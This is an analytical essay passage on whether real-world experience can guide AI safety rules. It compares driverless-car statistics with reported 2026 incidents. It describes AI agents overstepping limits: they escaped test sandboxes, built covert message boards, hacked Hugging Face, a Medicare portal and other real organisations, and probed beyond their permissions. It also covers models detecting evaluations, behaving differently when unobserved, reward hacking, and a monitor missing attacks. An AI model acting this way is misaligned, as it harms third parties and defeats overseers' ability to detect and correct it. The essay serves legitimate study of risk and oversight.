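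If the fleet killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. A later engineering paper, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), objected that RAND and others had used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which doesn't need that approximation.

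Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove a driverless car safe by test-driving it before sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road. A regulator who required statistical proof of safety before sale would therefore never get it.

American regulators did not insist on having such evidence first, but it is now available. Waymo, formerly Google's driverless-car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety,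 reports a rate of crash involvement 68 per cent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

The results apply to the roads where Waymo drives, which according to Quartz (2026) are all urban and mapped in advance. They also don't answer Kalra and Paddock's question, because Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and the 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died.

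A short record with no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety. In Atlanta, Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles and presents this as a 100 per cent reduction. At the human rate there would have been about 1.9, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 15 per cent chance of having none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

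Waymo's overall record is convincing mainly because less severe car crashes are much more common than fatal ones. For every death on American roads there were about 70 reported injuries, so bad driving will show up in a fleet's injury record within a few million miles. Fraud and small-scale hacking using AI may also happen often enough to provide this kind of early evidence. It's much less clear that loss of control over AI has a common, mild version whose frequency would indicate how likely the severe version is.

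### Three intrusions in 141,006 runs

AI companies can collect some kinds of experience very quickly, since they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for tests in which a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise.

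With only three incidents in 141,006 runs, the observed rate depends heavily on chance. Three or more incidents would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time if the true average for that many runs were 0.6, and three or fewer would occur about as often if it were 8.8. Dividing both averages by 141,006 gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs.

This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but these were not. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which were repeats of the same exercise and attacked the same organisation. One outside company had built all the exercises concerned, and they all had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between that company and Anthropic. Counting runs gives a rate of 4 per 100,000, but arguably only one thing went wrong, and we can infer very little from a single event about how often such misunderstandings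 happen.

It's also unclear what number to divide by. Anthropic chose runs in which it thought Claude could have got onto the internet, but most of its hacking exercises have no connection, and a model in a properly sealed exercise can't break into a real system. In at least two of the incidents, the model had also failed to reach the fictional target it was meant to attack. If, for illustration, only 600 runs had both a live connection and an unreachable target, six intrusions would mean a rate of 1 in 100, about 500 times the first estimate.

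In September, Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, thousands of times lower than the July figure, even though the models hadn't changed and most of the added transcripts probably gave them no comparable opportunity for a similar incident.

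Incidents can also go unnoticed if nobody is looking for them. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR agreed, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The fourth incident involved an early version of that model. Nobody knew in March that the January intrusion had happened, so a lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed. This doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which concerned a much larger kind of harm from the released model.

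### Why AI experience goes out of date

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can break this assumption, because the repair may introduce a worse fault. They could see no way to become confident in the fix from operation alone except to run the program for a long time afterwards. A new AI model is a far bigger change than a bug fix, and companies release one every few months. To show within six months that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need 60,000 copies running without a disaster, and the copies would have to fail independently.

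Copies of an AI model don't fail independently, because they share the same weaknesses. They serve different customers and perform different tasks, so together they provide a lot of evidence about everyday mistakes. But if a model misbehaves only when it finds a chance to seize control of an important system, and no copy has had that chance, running a million copies provides no more evidence about that misbehavior than running one.

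Anthropic's later tests give some idea of how much models can differ. Anthropic built simulated versions of the faulty hacking exercise and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software. It also set tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its test environment.

| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape from the test environment |
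|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who had studied Opus 4.8 would have badly underestimated Mythos 5. Results don't carry over well between tasks either. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use, and it warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

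People's behavior changes, as well as the models. A car's safety record is useful partly because road conditions don't adapt to make it crash. Criminals, by contrast, look for whatever a model's safeguards miss and share what works. A safeguard that has stopped every attack for a year might fail every day once somebody publishes a way around it. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the chance of failure stays constant.

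New abilities also create failures that older models couldn't have had. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025, and the earliest intrusion it has found dates from January 2026. The intrusions took between 10 and 34 hours of continuous work, which earlier models may have been unable to sustain. If so, the first eleven months without a known intrusion were no reason to expect that 2026 would be safe. Anthropic's tests before release didn't reveal the risk either. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

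### Getting more from near misses

Safety engineers can learn about rare disasters from the more common events that might have led to one. In precursor analysis, they break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. When some of those steps occur, they estimate how likely the rest were to follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long graded reactor mishaps this way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 AI test environments has an accidental internet connection, that a model in such an environment attacks a real target 1 time in 10, and that monitoring software misses 1 attack in 20. Multiplying these gives one unstopped attack per 20,000 tests. A developer would need about 60,000 tests without an unstopped attack to show directly that the rate was no higher than that, but could roughly estimate the rate from a few hundred well-chosen tests of each step.

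Reading individual cases also helps. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers, which the total number of crashes would not have shown.

AI developers, unlike other engineers, can replay a near miss to estimate roughly how often the same situation would have ended worse. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from its latest model having stopped an attack when it identified its target as real. For the September analysis, researchers restarted that model many times from the point where it had stopped. It stopped again in only about 5 or 6 per cent of the replays, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

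Multiplying the failure rates of the steps is valid only if one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor then treated them as simulated too. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. In the invented example, if whatever leads a model to attack also makes the monitor miss the attack nearly every time, the combined rate rises from 1 in 20,000 towards 1 in 1,000.

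In the 1980s and 1990s, software engineers hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write several versions of a program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can show by experiment that the versions are independent enough to achieve a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since this would take as much testing as measuring that rate directly.

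Precursor analysis also requires people to know the steps that lead to an accident. Reactor engineers can list many of the ways a core might overheat. Nobody has a comparable list for loss of control over AI, so a near miss could go unrecognised because it doesn't fit any sequence anyone has imagined. Even a recognised near miss can be hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

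### What would settle the matter

Regulators would first need exposure counts, which measure how often something could have gone wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had crash reports from several driverless-car companies but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others' mileage wasn't available. The AI equivalent of mileage would have to be more specific than the number of users or runs. For the Anthropic incidents, it would be the number of runs in which a model had a live connection and some reason to use it.

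They would also need near-miss data from every leading developer, in a common format and with enough detail for outsiders to check it. Public databases of incidents are a start. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by AI. It dates the intrusions to between April and July, so it leaves out the one from January, which Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed. An investigator with access to the original transcripts could do much better. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to those transcripts, to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to staff, who may share confidential information.

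Evidence that results carry over from one model to the next is the hardest to get. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A developer could test such a claim by publishing a prediction of how often its next model will misbehave in a fixed set of situations, then letting outsiders measure the actual rate. Several accurate predictions in a row would be a reason to apply experience with old models to new ones, at least for the kinds of failure in the set. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests how slowly that trust should grow. After n successes and no failures, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, eight correct predictions would still leave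 a 1 in 10 chance that the ninth would be wrong.

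## Which AI risks give feedback quickly enough

Experience can improve a safety principle only if people notice failures in time and draw the right lesson from them. For some AI risks this is easy. A shop whose chatbot offers everyone a 90 per cent discount will probably find out within a day. But in June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody in the government knew until September.

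### Five tests of useful feedback

Five questions help to show how much people can learn about a risk as they go:

- How often does the harm occur? By the rule of three, it takes a very long clean record to show that a rare harm is rare enough.
- How long is the detection lag, meaning the time between a harm or failure and its recognition by someone able to act on it?
- Can anyone trace the harm to AI, and preferably to a particular model?
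- Can people undo the harm, or at least change course before it happens again?
- Does the system behave the same when someone is watching it?

Whether a lag is long depends on how fast the technology changes. Six months would be tolerable for a product that stays the same for a decade, but an AI developer may have already withdrawn a model by the time a lesson about it arrives six months later. Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose point of view one takes. A fatal car crash is irreversible for the victim, but the manufacturer can still recall the car. The timing of principles should depend on whether society can still correct the mistake.

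Experience can be useless if even one condition for learning from it is missing. For example, if a harm happens every day and people notice it at once, but nobody can tell whether AI caused it, officials will learn very little about AI from it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. A risk is more urgent if it already causes frequent harm, spreads fast and leaves little time to intervene. Its consequences are worse if the harm would reach many people, last long and be hard to reverse. Urgent but local harms need a rapid response, while harms that build up slowly across society need long-term monitoring. When a risk is urgent and its consequences could be widespread and irreversible, developers should test for dangerous abilities before deployment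 and keep a way to take over the system, roll it back or shut it down. Routine reviews are enough for all other risks.

Frequent harm makes a risk more urgent on the grid, and in the five tests it means that officials already have plenty of evidence. Both are true of fraud, which governments have to act on quickly but already know a lot about.

The grid does not cover traceability or behaviour under observation. An official could reasonably assign job losses among young people to long-term monitoring, track them for ten years, and still not know how many AI had caused.

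The grid is also hard to use for a catastrophe that has never happened. Urgency depends partly on existing harm, so an official might decide that loss of control over AI isn't urgent and only needs monitoring. The World Internet Conference paper avoids this by calling for particular caution, before deployment, with advances that could lead to superintelligence. But it sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so someone who doubted the danger could place it elsewhere on the grid.

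### Fraud and faulty outputs

AI-assisted fraud is common, and its victims usually notice it eventually. The World Internet Conference reports that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and get access to accounts, information or money. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down after people reported it.

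The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which uses software to collect and sort news reports, has about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Some of the rise may come from greater media interest or from changes in how the monitor works, so the figures don't show how fast actual harm is growing. Still, thousands of cases a year are enough to show which tricks criminals use and which defences fail.

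Tracing the harm to AI is less reliable. Investigators can often recognise a cloned voice or a fabricated video, but a fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Some decisions don't depend on knowing whether AI was used. A bank that telephones customers before making an unusual payment will stop frauds either way. But a regulator deciding what to require of AI developers needs to know how much of the fraud depends on their models.

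Faulty outputs give the quickest feedback when the user can see the damage. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes. The cause was obvious, and the platform quickly added safeguards, including separate databases for development and for customer use. A handful of such cases could lead to a general principle, such as that an agent must not be able to destroy what its owner can't restore, without any theory of AI risk.

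Other faulty outputs stay hidden because nobody sees what the right answer would have been. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, she won't know why, and the employer will never find out how well she would have done. These errors may be very frequent, but they provide feedback only if somebody audits the decisions.

Organisations also learn little from everyday experience about failures that many of them would share. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which found that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models. A bank learns from small outages how to manage for an hour without its AI supplier, but not what would happen if all banks lost the same supplier on the same day. Regulators would have to study that with exercises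 and simulations.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computer systems during tests and research tasks that were not supposed to involve this. These incidents are useful for measuring how long detection takes because the developers have published dates and, in most cases, the damage was limited.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left other agents a note in Artifactory, a service from which OpenAI's isolated test machines could download software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they began using the service as a message board. On 26 May, one of them found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message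 board.

On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. Security staff blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The hacking tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

They attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Its staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The staff still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

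Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert there on 19 July started the investigation that connected OpenAI to the attack a day later. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) cites a talk that OpenAI gave in August. According to the talk, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

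OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began, but 55 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their brief therefore excluded the earlier period, when a response might have prevented the attack.

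The Australian intrusion took much longer to become known. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

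OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff found the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

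The harm was minor. OpenAI told reporters that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But a worse intrusion that left equally few traces would have had the same lag. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to report partial information sooner.

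Anthropic's intrusions, described earlier, add two more long lags:

| Intrusion (2026) | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the victim found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Within days, through its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | 24 September |
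| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, from Anthropic | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By September, from Anthropic | September |

Much of the delay occurred because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had identified three, the earliest from April. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported "a small number" of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on public services. By the time of the Australian inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more.

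The victim of an AI intrusion can sometimes detect it quickly without being able to trace it. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but nobody connected it with Claude until Anthropic searched its own transcripts. Hugging Face also knew quickly that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whose. The developer has the logs needed to explain the harm, and if it keeps them but never reads them, it can go on for months believing that nothing has happened.

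These lags can therefore get much shorter. A company can monitor runs as they happen, and a government can require prompt reports and make sure someone reads them. Agent intrusions now happen often enough and leave detailed enough records for experience to inform principles about them. But a company can fix a problem quickly and still learn the wrong lesson, as OpenAI did in July. Its staff treated the agents' activity as a problem with one service, repaired the service, and had a bigger problem within a week.

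### Jobs and emotional dependence

Some harms may build up over years without any single incident to report. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. We would expect this pattern if companies were using AI for work they used to give to beginners. But the World Internet Conference points out that the bank could not separate the effect of AI from other influences, such as changes in how companies hire.

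The American evidence is similar. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" research, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers. But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

Such a gap could have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. Both would hurt young applicants most, since it is easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people. These explanations should become less convincing if the gap keeps growing long after interest rates and recruitment have settled. Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not would help more, though the adopters may differ in other ways, such as being better managed.

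Either method could take years to produce a clear answer, and five years is a short lag in labour economics. A government could then subsidise entry-level jobs, but someone who had failed to find one at 22 would already have missed the early experience that the rest of a career depends on.

Experiments can show whether AI caused a harm, at least when the effect appears quickly. The World Internet Conference describes a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students. Those who could use an AI tutor that gave direct answers did better in practice sessions. When they lost access to it, they scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. The practice results alone would have suggested that the tutor was working well. People who wait for experience therefore also have to choose what to measure, and the easiest measure may mislead them.

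Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder still to study. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be lonelier because of it, or may have started because she was lonely. She may also enjoy the conversations and not want to complain. Researchers could follow people with and without access to a companion chatbot for several years, but the models would probably have changed a lot by the end. The World Internet Conference lists effects on mental health, judgement and relationships as needing attention, but doesn't try to estimate their size.

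So both risks are hard to trace. They are less dangerous than an irreversible catastrophe, because society can still change its policy after five or ten years. But if governments wait for clear evidence on these questions, ordinary monitoring may never provide it.

### The biology trial

An AI-assisted biological attack could kill many people, so it would be unethical to wait for a few attacks to learn how much AI helps. Developers do see some attempts to get such help. As the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee mentions in the Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one user had sought help making chikungunya, a virus with no treatment, more harmful. An attempt is evidence that someone wants to do harm, but it doesn't show whether the model would have made much difference.

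Hong and colleagues tried to measure that difference with safe laboratory work, the approach Karnofsky had described. In their randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, 5.2 per cent of those with access to AI models completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

The percentages match 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a large effect. A 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by more than three-quarters or more than doubling it. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling would have needed about 640 people, roughly four times as many as took part. The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that these models turned most beginners into competent laboratory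 workers, but it doesn't show that the marginal risk was zero.

The models also dated from mid-2025. Trials like this take so long that developers can release one or two new generations of models before the results appear. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Two months after this trial was published, an international group of experts warned that AI's progress in tasks such as designing pathogens was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The two findings can both be true, because designing a pathogen and doing the laboratory work require different skills, and a model might help with one long before it helped with the other.

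Evidence that AI is dangerous usually stays valid longer than evidence that it is safe. If the trial had found that AI tripled the success rate, it would be reasonable to assume that next year's models would help at least as much, unless their developers added safeguards. But a finding that last year's models made no difference is weak evidence about next year's. A government could help keep the evidence current by repeating the large trial every year or two and giving each new model a cheaper test in between, such as having it advise a few beginners on the hardest step. If several rounds showed how scores on the cheaper test related to success in the laboratory, the scores could give a rough warning between trials. The government would still be relying on tests and models of the risk rather than experience of the harm, because the harm is what it is trying to prevent.

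### Evaluation awareness

A dangerous model can look safe in tests for loss of control if it can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Suppose that a model would misbehave in 1 out of 100 real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 1,000 tests, only about 50 show how it would really behave. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 50 is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If the model could not recognise tests at all, the chance of a perfect record would be 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. In general, if the model would misbehave with probability p and recognises a share r of the tests, the chance of a clean record over n tests is

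(1 − p(1 − r))<sup>n</sup>

When r is 1, this equals 1 no matter how many tests the developer runs. The developer usually doesn't know r, so it can't simply correct for the error.

A model that behaves well only when tested might still be caught in real use, where its misbehaviour would appear at its true rate. This would probably happen with small offences, but the first real attempt to escape human control might itself be the disaster. A model could also treat any situation in which people could stop it as a test.

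When models did severe harm in Anthropic's simulated versions of its hacking incidents, their written reasoning usually treated the environment as fake. This is roughly the reverse of the main worry about tests, which is that models will behave better when they recognise one. In 76 per cent of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, its reasoning treated the computers as real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm only after stating that the environment was fake.

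The models were right that they were in a simulation, so the results are hard to interpret. A model that attacks what it correctly takes for a simulation might behave well elsewhere, so the tests may exaggerate the danger. But during the real incident, Mythos 5 had also written, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

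Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so something about being in the middle of a difficult task seems to have biased the model's reasoning. When questioned, the model was also more willing to admit possible harm if researchers said that no outside observer would see the answer, which is a fairly direct failure of the test of behaving the same when watched.

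Experiments like these can partly get around evaluation awareness. Developers can change one detail of a transcript at a time and see whether the model behaves differently, without having to trust what it writes about its own beliefs. They can also examine its internal activity, though Anthropic thought that evidence was weak in this case. Anthropic still describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem, and expects it to get harder as models become more capable.

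### Whether small failures predict large ones

If minor failures reliably came before major ones, people could learn about loss of control from harmless incidents, much as road engineers learn from minor collisions. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for and against this pattern.

The strongest evidence that small failures matter comes from an experiment in which training a model to cheat also made it more willing to attack another organisation's computers. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. It then put this version and eight ordinary models into a simplified copy of the situation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The version trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 26 to 52 per cent, while none of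 the ordinary models did.

OpenAI's records suggest a similar progression. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents tried to probe hidden files, network settings and the limits of the available tools more often as training went on. They also sent each other more unauthorised messages. The attack itself grew out of the models' failure to solve certain tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. A developer who had known what to look for could have seen that impossible tasks were bringing out the worst behaviour. OpenAI found these trends only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with lessons from the incident.

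Other measurements make prediction look much harder. Anthropic counted how often its models showed a mild form of biased reasoning in training, such as finding a loophole in an instruction. At the end of training, Mythos 5 did this in 2.0 per cent of episodes, slightly less often than any of the four other models compared. It then did far worse than the others in the simulated hacking exercise. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained on different mixtures of tasks, but Anthropic also says it is unclear how closely the mild form relates to the severe one.

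An early warning can also be too weak to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other was not, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour, so everyday experience of a system again favoured the worse choice.

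It seems that a small failure can show which kinds of large failure are possible, but not how likely they are. Regulators could use reports of cheating and boundary-testing to decide what developers must investigate, but a fall in such reports would not show that the risk of losing control had fallen by the same amount.

### What counts as a warning

People also disagree about what the incidents mean. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and Anthropic used the same phrase for its own cases and others from that summer. Bhattacharjee concludes in the Hindustan Times that the evidence favours setting rules early and enforcing them. He reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a cleverer swarm of agents could seize much of the internet within a year. He also reports that President Donald Trump called the industry's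 safety warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

A more careful sceptic could accept every fact about the incidents and still find them reassuring, because they suggest that small failures are prompting corrections before larger ones arrive, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The agents did limited damage, people found out, and developers changed their training and monitoring. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful less than half as often as Mythos 5.

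Those who take the opposing view put more weight on how the failures were found and fixed. Several went unnoticed for months, OpenAI's first repair lasted less than a week, and Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. If the agents had been capable of lasting damage, the same lags would have been disastrous. The two sides mainly disagree about whether detection and repair will improve faster than the agents' abilities. How long failures take to find and fix over the next few years, and how often they recur, would be evidence on that question. The number of incidents would be harder to use, since better monitoring raises the count.

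Organisations tend to grade incidents by the damage done. Services Australia marked the Medicare intrusion as "low" in impact, which was reasonable for a portal that held aggregate statistics. But the intrusion was important evidence about AI agents, because an agent doing ordinary research had met a refusal and hacked its way around it. A warning system that passed on only the most damaging cases would have left this incident out.

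### The risks compared

The table gives a rough judgement on each test. The last column shows whether experience can inform a safety principle, whether officials must rely on tests and models of the risk, or whether experts disagree about what the evidence means. A risk's place in the table can change. For instance, the lag for agent intrusions would fall from months to minutes if developers monitored every run and told the victims immediately.

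| Risk | How often it occurs | Detection lag | Traceable to AI? | Can society correct it? | Same behaviour when watched? | What can inform principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Very often | Usually days to months | Often for voices and video, rarely for text | Yes, though victims may lose their money | Mostly, but criminals adapt | Experience |
| Visible faulty outputs | Very often | Minutes to days | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Experience |
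| Hidden faulty outputs | Probably often | Months or years | Only through audits | Partly | Mostly | Experience, if someone audits the decisions |
| Failure of a shared AI supplier | Rarely on a large scale | Minutes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Tests and models |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | More than 100 organisations notified by OpenAI | Days to about seven months | Yes, with the developer's logs | So far | Not reliably | Experience and tests; experts disagree about what the incidents predict |
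| Fewer jobs for young workers | Possibly widespread | Years | Disputed | Partly | Not relevant | Experts disagree |
| Emotional dependence | Unknown | Probably years | With difficulty | Partly | Unknown | Experts disagree |
| Biological misuse | No known mass-casualty attack | Possibly too long to contain an outbreak | With difficulty | Perhaps not | Uncertain | Tests and models |
| Loss of control | No known catastrophic case | Unknown | Uncertain | Perhaps not | Not reliably | Tests and models; experts disagree about how much small failures reveal |

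## When waiting to decide is worth its cost

Even if experience will eventually show how serious an AI risk is, a government can lose more by waiting than by acting on a guess. Much depends on what the government could still undo once it knew. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about forests and roads.

### Option value

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 by flooding a valley for a dam. Leaving the valley wild is worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds, and a survey will show which within a year. The wild valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares only averages would build now. She would do better to wait for the survey. If the wild valley turns out to be worth 18, she keeps it. If it turns out to be worth nothing, she builds a year late and gains, say, 9. Waiting is therefore worth 13.5 on average, which is 3.5 more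 than building now. That difference is called option value, which is what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty of this kind can lower the net benefit of a project that does irreversible environmental damage. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The planner in the example likewise waits even though she cares only about the average outcome.

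The effect has exceptions, mainly when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

The early examples all favour protection, because a company can resume pollution after a ban but nobody can restore a ruined ecosystem. With AI, the rule itself might be irreversible. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that companies mostly can't recover what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more. The same reasoning seems to apply to the cost of complying with a law. A developer that builds a secure data centre to satisfy a safety rule won't get its money back if the legislature repeals the rule a year later. Firms paid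 to run the tests a rule requires will also lobby against its repeal.

So option value, like Collingridge's advice, favours whichever choice is easier to undo, whether that is restricting a model or releasing it.

### A rule that might not be needed

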